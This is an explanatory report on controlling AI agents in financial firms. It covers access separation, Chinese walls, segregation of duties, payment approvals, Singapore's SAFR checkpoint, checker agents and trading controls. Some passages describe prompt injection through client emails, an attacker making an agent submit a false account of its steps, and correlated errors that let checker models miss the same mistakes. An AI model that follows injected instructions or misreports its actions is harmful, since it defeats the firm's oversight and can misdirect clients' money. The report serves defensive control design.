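Removing names is not enough to mask a record. Suppose the wealth manager has 10,000 clients whose dates of birth are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days. Roughly 71% of them would be the only client born on their date. Anyone who knew a client's date of birth could probably find her record and read her holdings. If the software keeps only the year of birth, each client would share a birth year with about 124 others. An unusual holding, such as a large stake in a small family company, could still identify her.

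Emails are harder to mask than tables, because the identifying detail may be a remark about a husband's funeral or a house sale. Software that removes every such remark also removes much of what makes clients' emails difficult for an agent. Invented emails don't need masking, but they are often too easy because their writers tend to state clearly what the client wants.

The wealth manager could use synthetic clients in development and add masked balances and trading histories in test, where it needs realistic volumes. It has no good reason to copy live records there unchanged. When a fault appears only with one real client, an engineer can examine it in production through the read-only copy, then create a synthetic client with the same unusual feature.

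### Separating clients inside production

The wealth manager's agent has its own service account, which can read every client's holdings. An adviser who may see only her own clients' files could therefore ask the agent about another adviser's clients. The firm can prevent this by checking each request against both the adviser's permissions and the agent's, and allowing only what both permit. If the adviser may open all the files of her 80 clients, and the agent may read holdings but not tax files, the agent working for her can read only those 80 clients' holdings. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. It also wants the records to show in what capacity the agent was acting.

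Some tasks start without an employee, for example when a client's email arrives. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for financial firms' security teams that covers this case. Every task receives a "Security Context" when it begins, whether a person, an alert or a schedule started it. The context lists the user and role, the data, tools and document collections that the task may use, and an expiry time. Each component checks the context before acting and refuses to act if it is missing. A component may pass on a narrower version of the context but never a wider one.

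At the wealth manager, the firm's software would take a single client number from the verified sender's address of an incoming email and put it in the context before the model reads anything. Fatouros and colleagues do not claim to have proved the design in production, and it does not stop an agent from misusing data that the context allows. Existing access systems may also not support it well. IMDA notes that they are usually built around a single individual and work poorly when an agent serves several users with different permissions or creates other agents.

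Document search needs the same limits. Many of the first large AI systems in banks were search assistants. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) gives the example of Morgan Stanley, whose staff can question tens of thousands of the bank's own research reports. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which such an assistant reveals the signing date of a confidential merger to someone on the public side of a bank, who should know only public information.

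The firm has to filter documents before the model sees them, because a model that has read about a merger can describe the deal in words that no filter on its answers will recognise. Each stored passage should therefore carry the access rules of its source document, and the search should cover only passages the user may open. The rules also have to be current. If the search index copies them only at midnight, a banker who leaves a deal at noon can search its papers for another 12 hours. *Generative AI on Wall Street* adds that a large expansion of the user group should need new approval from both the business and its risk staff.

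The agent's memory can carry client data past all of these checks. If the agent answers one client and then drafts a letter to another in the same session, the first client's holdings are still in the text the model receives and could end up in the letter without another database request. The firm should start a new session for each client and delete the old session's temporary files. It can keep useful notes, such as a client's preference for phone calls, in a store under that client's number that only tasks for that client can open.

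IMDA also recommends limiting the memory that several agents share. In one of its examples, the blockchain company Stability Solutions gave its public-facing agent a separate memory, filled with a dataset that its internal agents had selected. This keeps outsiders away from the main store, but relying on language models to decide what is safe to share is a weaker control than a fixed rule.

### When two clients compete

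Banks have long kept information barriers, or *Chinese walls*, between staff who advise competing companies. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into rules a computer can enforce. In its model, what a person may open next depends on what they have already opened.

The model assigns every file to one company and groups competing companies into *conflict classes*. A new user may open any company's files, but can then never open those of another company in the same class. In symbols, let *y* be a file's company and *x* its conflict class. A user may open file *r* only if, for every file *c* that the user has opened before, either *x*(*c*) ≠ *x*(*r*) or *y*(*c*) = *y*(*r*).

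A second rule lets a user write to a company's files only if the user has not read confidential files about any other company. Without this rule, a user could copy information into a file that people on the other side of the wall can read.

Suppose two deal teams at a bank share one agent with one memory. The North team advises Oil Company A, and the South team advises its competitor, Oil Company B. Both teams also use files about Bank A, which is in a different conflict class. The model would treat the agent's requests as follows.

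| Request, in order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For North, read Oil Company A's files | Allowed | The agent has read nothing before |
| For North, read Bank A's files | Allowed | Banks and oil companies are in different classes |
| For South, read Oil Company B's files | Refused | The agent has already read a competitor's files |
| For North, save notes on Oil Company A in Bank A's files | Refused | South can read Bank A's files |
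| For North, save a memo in Oil Company A's files | Refused | The agent has also read Bank A's confidential files |

The third refusal in the table blocks ordinary work. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, criticised the writing rule as very restrictive. Kessler's version permits more writing but adds new walls as information spreads. Under it, the bank could presumably let the agent save its notes in Bank A's files and then close those files to South.

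The second request for oil files shows that a single agent cannot serve both teams, so the bank needs two instances, each with its own memory, credentials and sandbox. Brewer and Nash warn against treating one person's different programs as different users, since an analyst could then open both companies' files by switching programs. The bank must therefore keep one access history for each banker across all programs, and must prevent members of North from using South's instance. Two instances that share nothing can reasonably have separate histories, because neither has access to what the other has read. If they share a memory, a search cache or a readable log, the bank should count them as one user.

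Creating an instance for each deal also makes the rules simpler to apply. Brewer and Nash found that fixed permissions can enforce a wall if the firm assigns companies to users in advance. Users then can't choose companies themselves, which an analyst may dislike but which doesn't matter for an agent.

The bank still has to keep a full history of which files each person has read. If a banker on South falls ill, current permissions will not show whether her possible replacement once read Oil Company A's files. Clearing an agent's memory should therefore never delete the record of which files it showed to whom.

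The model allows everyone to read *sanitised* information, which no longer reveals the company it came from. For example, North's agent could use the range of interest rates that oil companies pay. Sanitising fails in the same way as weak masking. If the range covers only two companies, either one can exclude its own rate and learn the other's. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitising works and set aside the problem of inference.

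Conflict classes can also be too crude. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) recounts Lin's 1989 objection that two parties can each have a conflict with a third without having one with each other. A conglomerate might compete with an oil company and with a shipping line that do not compete with each other. Putting all three in one class blocks harmless work, while putting the shipping line in a separate class leaves its conflict with the conglomerate uncontrolled. A list of conflicting pairs avoids both errors, but compliance staff have to update it for every new deal.

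### What separation costs

Grigorev put two websites on shared infrastructure, against Claude's advice, because he thought separate setups were not worth the trouble or expense. Besides extra servers, a financial firm has to maintain a simulated order system and realistic test data, and pay for model use in test. Agent instances kept to separate deals can't reuse each other's work. Keeping clients apart also requires more staff. Brewer and Nash show that five competing companies need at least five analysts, and while a bank can copy an agent cheaply, the people who check its work also have to stay on one side of the wall.

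Releases also become slower. Guda and colleagues had a person approve each document and accepted the resulting delay before new policies reached their agents. A cautious rollout also takes time. If the wealth manager handles 150 emails a day and sends only 5% of them to release 14, a fault that affects one email in 200 will take nearly four weeks to appear on average.

IMDA advises firms to make their test environments as close to production as they can, but to weigh that against the risk of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. Some faults appear only with live data, however good the test. Guda and colleagues discovered in production that roughly one in nine applicants could not complete the identity check. It required two contact channels, and these applicants had only one that worked, often because they had lost access to an old email account. Invented test applicants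 would probably all have had both a phone number and an email address. The team considered a separate route for the excluded applicants but rejected it as too expensive and, with only one channel, not secure enough.

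## How are duties divided when an agent does part of the work?

Firms divide duties so that nobody can both take an improper step and hide it. Barings, a British merchant bank, is the standard example of a firm that did not divide them. Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures trading in Singapore and also managed the back office, which confirmed, recorded and settled his trades. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888 and had the reporting software changed so that most reports to London left the account out. Head office kept sending the money he requested for deposits at the exchange without checking his requests against clients' positions. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that somebody else run the back office, but the bank had not made the change when it collapsed in February 1995 with losses of more than £800 million.

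An AI agent can accumulate conflicting powers by accident as it is given more tools. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns about an agent that can create suppliers, approve their invoices and release the payments. Checks inside each system may miss the conflict. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* describes a company, possibly hypothetical, that paid more in commission than it earned on 87 deals. Its segregation-of-duties checks raised no alert because the conflict arose across four business systems, not within any one of them. A firm should therefore list what an agent can do across all the firm's systems before deciding whether the agent's duties conflict.

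### Rules for who may change a record

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson turned old bookkeeping practice into rules a computer can enforce. Military systems of the time mainly controlled who could read secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that a business cares more about who can change its records, and how.

In their model, users can change protected data only through approved programs, called transformation procedures. Each procedure must leave the data in a valid state. For a client's cash account, that could mean the opening balance plus receipts minus payments equals the closing balance. A separate program checks this.

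The system also keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data, and refuses everything else. On the payments queue, the wealth manager's list might let the agent's service account run "propose payment" and an operations clerk run "approve payment". Someone must certify that the list divides duties properly, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. This last rule would have stopped Leeson from deciding what went into the reports on his own trading.

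The model also covers data from outside, such as a client's email. Any procedure that accepts such data must either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever the data contains. Every procedure must also write enough information to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation.

These rules keep the books consistent, but they don't ensure that a payment is the one the client wanted. If the agent sells £40,000 of bonds when the client meant £60,000, the accounts still balance. Clark and Wilson also recognised that dividing duties fails when the people involved collude.

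A firm can divide duties in two ways. Under *static* segregation, an account that can propose a payment can never approve one. Under *dynamic* segregation, an account may hold both permissions but cannot use them on the same payment. A firm with only two operations clerks needs the dynamic kind, so that each can approve the other's work.

Dynamic segregation works only if the software records who did what to each payment. Some access systems check for conflicts only within a single login session, so an agent that starts a new session for every task could propose a payment in one session and approve it in the next. To prevent this, the software should keep the history with the payment.

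Static segregation usually suits agents better. Unlike a second clerk, a second service account costs almost nothing, so the firm saves little by letting one account do both jobs.

### Six duties in one payment

The client who raised £40,000 from her bond fund now wants the money in her bank account. *Initiating* the payment means preparing an instruction with the amount and destination. *Approving* it means checking the instruction against her request and agreeing to it. *Executing* it means sending the instruction to the bank, and *recording* it means entering the payment in the firm's ledger. *Reconciling* means comparing the ledger with the bank's statement. *Changing the rules* means altering the limits, the list of approvers or the stored bank details that the other duties depend on.

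A cautious firm could use this matrix to decide which pairs of duties a single agent may hold.

| | Approve | Execute | Record | Reconcile | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initiate** | No | Only with another party's approval | Notes only | No | No |
| **Approve** | – | Only if another party initiated | No | No | No |
| **Execute** | – | – | No | No | No |
| **Record** | – | – | – | No | No |
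| **Reconcile** | – | – | – | – | No |

An agent may send the bank a payment it proposed if the payment system first verifies that someone else approved it. A simpler option is to have ordinary software send each payment after approval, so that the agent never executes anything. In maker-checker, the checker's click often both approves and releases the payment, which is safe as long as the checker did not also prepare it.

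The agent may add a note to the record, such as the client's reason for the withdrawal, but the ledger software should make the accounting entries. If an agent both moved money and kept the books, an error or injected text could cause it to record a payment that differed from the one it made.

Reconciling is a good task for a separate agent, because it involves comparing thousands of lines and needs only read access. The agent should get the statement directly from the bank. If the paying agent supplied it, the same mistake could appear in both documents, and the comparison would miss it. A person should decide what to do about any difference, since an agent that can write off differences can also hide them.

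In the matrix, an agent that can change the rules may not hold any other duty. If an agent could edit the client's stored bank details, a redirected payment would still pass the check that it matches the account on file.

### Whose authority the agent is using

Suppose the adviser types, "Pay client 2041 her £40,000 today," and the agent prepares the payment. If the adviser then approves it, one person has both requested and approved the payment. Because the agent has its own service account, the log shows two names, and software that only compares account names will accept the approval. A dishonest adviser could pay an accomplice this way, and an honest one who had typed the wrong client number might well reread it without noticing the mistake.

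The firm should record on whose behalf an agent is acting and refuse that person's approval of the agent's work. AWS's *Preparing for agentic AI* recommends preserving the original source of a request when one agent passes work to another, and being able to tell actions prompted by a user from those prompted by another agent. Without such records, an adviser could have one agent propose a payment and another approve it.

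The adviser could approve the earlier sale of bonds because the client's email had started the task, so she was checking somebody else's request. She would lose that independence if she could put text into the agent's mailbox, edit its standing instructions or change a client's details, because she could then create a request and approve it herself. Whenever she has altered something the agent relied on, the firm should treat her as the initiator and send the proposal to a colleague.

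### Tying an approval to one instruction

An approval is of little use if someone can change the payment afterwards. An agent might get approval to pay £40,000 to a client, then change the account number to fix an apparent error. If the payment system checks only that the payment number has approval, it will send the money to the new account.

The EU's rules on customer authentication (Delegated Regulation 2018/389) prevent this through *dynamic linking*. When a customer approves an online payment, her bank must show her the amount and the payee, and the resulting code must be specific to both. The code becomes invalid if either changes, and the bank may accept it only once. The rules don't cover a firm's internal approvals, but a firm can copy the design.

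The approval software writes the instruction in a fixed format, including the client number, both account numbers, the amount, the currency and an expiry time. It then calculates a hash of it, the same kind of fingerprint that Guda and colleagues used to detect altered policies. When the clerk approves, the software signs the hash together with a unique approval number.

The payment system recalculates the hash from the instruction it receives and checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the approval before. It must use a single step to check for earlier use and mark the approval as used. Otherwise, two copies of the instruction arriving at the same moment could both pass.

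The clerk also has to see the instruction that the software will sign. If the screen shows the agent's summary, she may read "£40,000 to the client's usual account" while the instruction contains a different account number. The approval software should build the screen from the instruction itself and compare the account number with the one on file. The EU rules likewise require payment companies to protect the information displayed to the payer.

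Batch payments need stricter checks than the EU rules require. When a customer approves several payments together, the authentication code must be specific to the total and the payees, so moving £5,000 from one payee to another in the same batch would not change anything the code has to cover. A firm that hashes every line of the batch would detect the change.

Even if each approval can be used only once, an agent can make the same payment twice under two approvals. If the agent receives no reply from the bank, it may treat the payment as failed and prepare another, which a different clerk approves in good faith. King Yew C, who responded as an individual to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, proposed a duplicate check that stores a key for each payment and refuses any later payment with the same key. He argued that even the smallest firm could afford the check and that it catches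 duplicates when nobody is monitoring payments. The key should come from the client's original request, because if each proposal received a new key, both payments would pass.

When payment software crashes after marking an approval as used, the firm may not know whether the money left. Staff should ask the bank before issuing a new approval.

The problem is harder when the agent belongs to the customer. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) says that EU and UK authentication rules assume a person enters a PIN, gives a fingerprint or answers a notification, and that none explicitly covers an agent doing so. It suggests time-limited tokens of narrow scope that show the customer has already authenticated herself. It also describes pre-funded "AI wallets" that let an agent spend up to a capped budget without approval for each payment. Both limit the loss, but the bank cannot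 tell from a spending cap whom the customer meant to pay.

IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a working draft with no official standing, similarly states that a computer can work out an instruction and a payment network can confirm who sent it, but neither step authorizes the transfer of a particular amount from one account to another.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that attack success fell from 98.3% to 7.7% with divided roles and a sandbox, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint that tested operating-system tasks, not financial ones.

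### Singapore's SAFR design, with one payment

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), published on 3 July 2026, applies many of these ideas to financial agents. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the authority developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, Mastercard and Visa. SAFR is not supervisory guidance nor, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a prediction of future guidance. The authority's AI risk management guidelines are a separate document.

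SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the checkpoint's four components. *Agent identity* ties each proposed action to a registered agent. The *controls repository* holds the rules, which may come from law, company policy, the product or the customer's instructions. The *disposition engine* checks the action against those rules and determines how it is handled. The *audit log* records every decision in a form that shows any later tampering. A structured record called the *governance envelope* passes between these components and contains the agent's intended action, its reasons and the supporting evidence.

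The client's £40,000 payment could pass through the checkpoint as follows, under rules invented for this example. The agent submits an envelope containing the payment, a reference to her email and the tool calls that retrieved her bank details. The identity component checks that the request comes from the wealth manager's registered payments agent, and the process stops if it cannot confirm this.

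The controls repository then supplies the relevant rules. This agent may propose payments only to accounts on file, the client must have enough cash, and a person must approve any payment above £10,000. The disposition engine also considers the context. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors from the paper: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is in regulatory terms, and whether it is unusual. The payment is ordinary for someone buying a house, but it is large and hard to reverse, so the engine escalates it.

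An operations clerk who did not request the payment now compares it with the client's email. If she approves, the payment system receives a single-use approval for that exact instruction and sends the money. The log records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the authority and rules that applied, the outcome, the reasons for it, and the time each stage took.

Other requests would lead to other outcomes.

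| Proposed action | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £40,000 to an account number found only in an email | Deny | The system refuses; the client must change her bank details through a separate process |
| Pay £40,000 to the account on file | Escalate | The payment waits for a person |
| Refund a £12 fee to the account on file | Auto-execute | The payment goes out without review |
| Move £2,000 between the client's own accounts at the firm for the first time | Observe | The transfer goes ahead, and staff receive a flag to review it |

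"Observe" suits the transfer because the firm can reverse it. "Observe" would be a poor choice for a payment to an outside bank, since the money might be gone before anyone read the flag.

When the engine executes a refund automatically, no second party looks at it. The people who wrote the rule have effectively approved all such refunds in advance. Anyone who controls the repository can therefore, in effect, approve payments, so the firm should divide that control. One person could propose a change to a limit and a risk manager could approve it, with no agent able to do either.

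The envelope also needs checking. Boksic reports the paper's warning that an attacker who controls an agent could make it submit a false but consistent account of its steps. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's traffic. His employer sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

According to Fintech News Singapore, firms can install SAFR by building the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or by putting a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its outbound calls. The gateway receives the actual payment request, which is better evidence of the amount and payee than the agent's description, but it cannot intercept calls that bypass it.

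Some of SAFR's controls are also less firm than others. Boksic distinguishes fixed checks, such as spending limits, from AI-specific and often probabilistic checks, such as whether the evidence supports the action. A probabilistic check can add a reason to escalate but should not be able to override a fixed limit.

SAFR's backers have applied it to payments and treasury operations, where agents carry out routine transactions within set limits. Rajah & Tann Asia and Fintech News Singapore describe these uses but give no error rates, so their accounts show that firms can build the design but not how well it works.

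### When the checker is another agent

AWS accepts either an agent or a person as the supervisor of critical actions. A second agent can check each payment in seconds and doesn't get tired, but its value depends on whether it catches the first agent's errors.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that a miss by one reveals nothing about the other and 1 means that they miss exactly the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is:

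P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.05², or 0.25%, of errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031, or 3.1%. Out of 1,000 wrong payments, one checker would let 50 through. An independent second checker would reduce that to two or three, but a correlated one would reduce it only to 31, because it misses 62% of the errors the first checker missed.

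Different language models make some of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Using a second provider's model to check an agent's work may therefore catch fewer mistakes than a firm expects.

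That 60% is how often two wrong answers match. It differs from the correlation of 0.6 in the example because *ρ* measures whether two checkers tend to fail on the same cases. The 60% also comes from models answering test questions, not checking payments, so a firm has to measure its own pair of checkers.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes were becoming more similar as models improved. If that trend has continued, a better checker could miss fewer errors overall but still miss errors that the first agent also misses.

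A firm should test the checker on mistakes the first agent has made, because errors that testers invent may be easier to find. A checker might catch 95% of payments with an extra zero, yet accept every misreading of "Keep 40 in the bonds and send me the rest" because it misreads the sentence the same way the first agent did.

The firm can also make the two agents' work less alike. It can give the second agent only the client's email and ask how much money she wants and where it should go, rather than asking whether the first agent's proposal looks right. Ordinary software then compares the second agent's answer with the proposal. Clerks have long used the same method, with two people typing in the same form separately. The agents should have separate memories, and the second should not see the first's reasoning.

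Using two agents doesn't solve prompt injection. If both read the same hidden instruction, both may follow it, and an attacker can write it to target both. Taking the payee's account from the firm's records protects the payment better than having two agents read it from the email.

The second agent is safest when it can stop a payment or send it to a person but cannot release one that would otherwise need human approval. If it misses a bad payment, the firm is then no worse off than it would be without the agent, provided that people don't check less carefully because they trust it. False alarms still add work. If the firm prepares 2,000 payments a day and the agent wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones, staff have about 40 extra cases to review each day.

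### When the checker is a person

A human reviewer can phone the client, notice that an email doesn't sound like her, or ask a colleague, but the amount of work makes this difficult. Reviewing 2,000 proposals a day at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If each reviewer can manage six hours of careful checking a day, the firm needs 17 reviewers. With only four, it has 24 hours of review time, or 43 seconds per proposal.

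Microsoft considers human review appropriate for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but points out that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. SAFR, as quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" at agents' volume and speed. Both Microsoft and Akka sell agent software and benefit when firms accept more automation, but agents can take more actions than people can review, which supports their argument.

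A reviewer with 43 seconds per proposal will probably start approving proposals without examining them. The firm can't detect this from her approval rate, because if one proposal in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and one who reads nothing approves 100%. The firm can learn more by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many she catches, provided that the payment system blocks every planted payment even if she approves it.

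The screen can also make rubber-stamping harder by requiring the reviewer to enter the amount and destination from the client's email before it shows the agent's proposal. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but she has to read the email. She should also be less likely to make the same errors as the agent, because seeing the proposal first may influence how she reads the email.

Risk-based thresholds let the firm focus its reviewers' time where an error would do the most harm. The rules could select payments to new accounts, any change to a client's bank details, and withdrawals that are large for that client. If they select 100 of the 2,000 proposals and each review takes ten minutes, the total is 16 hours and 40 minutes, which three people can handle. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggested dual authorisation above a value chosen by the firm. That is a useful starting point,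 but with a single value, a £9,000 withdrawal gets the same level of review whether the client is a millionaire or has £10,000 in savings.

The remaining 1,900 payments go out after automatic checks alone. The three reviewers have 80 minutes left, enough to examine a random sample of 25 at three minutes each. If the agent makes one particular mistake in every 200 payments, the samples have about a 92% chance of including an example within 20 working days. By then, around 190 wrong payments would have gone out. Random sampling can show that a threshold is too loose, but it does little to protect the clients whose payments have already gone wrong. The firm should therefore exempt only payments that are small enough for it to refund or easy to reverse.

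Each escalated payment also needs a deadline for review. Boksic says the SAFR paper criticises current practice, in which escalation is often just an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record for auditors. If nobody responds in time, the system should refuse the payment and tell the adviser, who can then warn a client who is waiting to complete a house purchase. If payments are escalated faster than reviewers can check them, the firm should slow the agent down or add reviewers, because shortening the reviews would lead to rubber-stamping again.

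## How is an agent connected to a trading system?

An agent should reach a market only through systems that it cannot change, each with its own limits and keys. An error in an order system can cost far more than one wrong payment. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its software traded incorrectly for 45 minutes while handling customer orders.

### From the agent's proposal to the exchange

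Suppose the client's bond fund trades on an exchange, and the agent proposes selling 400 units. The *order management system*, which tracks each order from proposal to completion, checks that she owns at least 400 units and waits for the adviser's approval. The order then goes to an execution algorithm, which can split a large order into smaller ones spread over the day so that the sale doesn't push down the price. Next, a *risk gateway* compares each outgoing order with fixed limits and forwards it to the firm's broker. The broker runs its own checks and sends the order to the exchange.

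| Step | Owner | Credentials the agent never holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | Technology team | The login that changes the agent's prompt, tools or permissions |
| Order management system | Dealing desk | The approver's login |
| Execution algorithm | Dealing desk or broker | The key that submits orders straight to the algorithm |
| Risk gateway | Risk team | The login that changes limits, and the key that connects the gateway to the broker |
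| Connection to the exchange | Broker | The broker's exchange login |

The agent's own account can only create proposals, but if the agent found the key the gateway uses to connect to the broker, it could send orders without the gateway checking them.

Orders at large banks follow a similar path. At Citigroup in London, traders entered orders in one system, a second split them into smaller *child orders*, and a router sent those to the exchanges, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Each system can introduce an error after the previous system's checks, so the last check should come after the last program that can create or change an order.

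### Three levels of access

InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that some American brokers are exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders, with varying degrees of human oversight. When FINRA described these agents in January, it had not changed its rules for them.

| Level | What the agent's account can do | What happens to a bad output | Main controls |
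|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Read prices, news and holdings | It may mislead whoever reads it | Egress limits and checks on sources |
| Proposing orders | Create proposals | It waits for someone to approve or refuse it | Independent approval and a cap on proposals |
| Submitting orders within limits | Send orders to the risk gateway | It reaches the market if it fits the limits | Order and total limits, live monitoring and a kill switch |

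A research agent can cause trades even without permission to submit orders. If a conventional trading program automatically buys every share the agent rates highly, each high rating is in effect an order. The firm should then apply the same controls as it would to an agent that submits orders.

The wealth manager gains little by letting its agent submit orders, because a client raising a house deposit can wait a few minutes for her adviser. A strategy that responds to prices within seconds is too fast for a person to handle each order, so the firm has to rely more on the limits.

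### What the American rule asks of a broker

The SEC adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, or that give customers access to one. An American wealth manager that uses a broker would normally encounter the rule through the broker's checks on its orders.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires the broker to have *pre-trade controls*, automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches a market. They must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also catch orders of the wrong price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and apparent duplicates.

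Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. A broker would struggle to show that it meets this requirement if an agent traded under a human trader's login. The broker must also block orders for securities that a customer may not trade, and make sure surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A narrow exception lets a broker assign some regulatory checks by contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the end client better, but it does not cover the financial limits. According to the National Law Review, a broker may buy its risk software from a vendor if it keeps exclusive control of the software and does not rely only on the vendor's description of how it works. A broker would clearly break the rule if a customer's agent could raise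 its own credit limit.

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The financial limits mainly protect the broker. If the broker lets the wealth manager trade millions of dollars a day, it has no reason to question one client's mistaken sale, so the wealth manager needs smaller limits of its own.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong when Knight updated its order router for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that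 Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second technician to check. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

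When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders carrying the flag and kept sending child orders for them because it received no signal that the orders were already complete. In 45 minutes, the router sent millions of orders and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* reports more than 4 million orders, but the SEC's findings give that figure as the number of completed trades.

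While looking for the fault, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of *short positions* (shares it had sold without owning them). It lost more than $460 million on these holdings and short positions. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case (2013), the first under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

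Knight had checks earlier in the order path, but no adequate ones between the router and the market. A separate program that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have blocked the excess. A similar check for the wealth manager's agent would block any order that took total sales above the 400 units the adviser had approved.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account whose $2 million limit was not linked to order entry, so exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. Senior staff noticed the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

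Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster recovery test, one desk kept using the test data to generate prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system, but the SEC found that the firm did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### What the European standard requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. It is more specific than the American rule, which leaves most of the design to the broker. It sets rules on testing and requires four pre-trade controls: price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range; a maximum value per order; a maximum number of units per order; and a cap on messages sent to the exchange. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends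 it.

The firm also needs a throttle on repeated trading, which must switch the system off after a set number of executions and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm may override its controls to submit a blocked order only for that specific trade and only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it.

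Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must come within five seconds of an event. The independent monitors can be outside contractors, but they cannot report to the trader.

The United Kingdom kept its own copy of the regulation when it left the EU. The FCA's handbook version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) shows that the chapter with these controls was last updated in October 2025. A firm that trades in both places should check the current text of both versions.

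The regulation does not mention AI. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers AI in algorithmic trading, along with pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing. A summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, says firms should use their annual self-assessments to consider how AI affects their trading algorithms.

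### When an agent's orders count as algorithmic trading

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These include whether to place the order, when, at what price and in what quantity. Software that only chooses which exchange receives an order, or processes a trade afterwards, does not count, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026).

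An agent's order may still fall under this definition even if an adviser approves it. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports ESMA's view that trading can be algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm determines any individual parameter.

If the client writes "sell 400 units at today's price" and the agent copies her instruction into an order, the firm can argue that the agent determined nothing. If she asks for £40,000 and the agent calculates that this means selling 400 units, the agent has arguably set the quantity. An agent that also chooses the time and price of the sale is easier to classify, because it has determined most of the order.

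ESMA's reading is broad, and a firm could respond that the definition refers to limited or no human intervention. That argument is stronger for an adviser who works out the quantity herself than for one who clicks "approve" on the agent's figure. In doubtful cases a firm could adopt the standard's main controls, since an agent that can send orders needs limits and a way to cancel those orders regardless of its legal classification.

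### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

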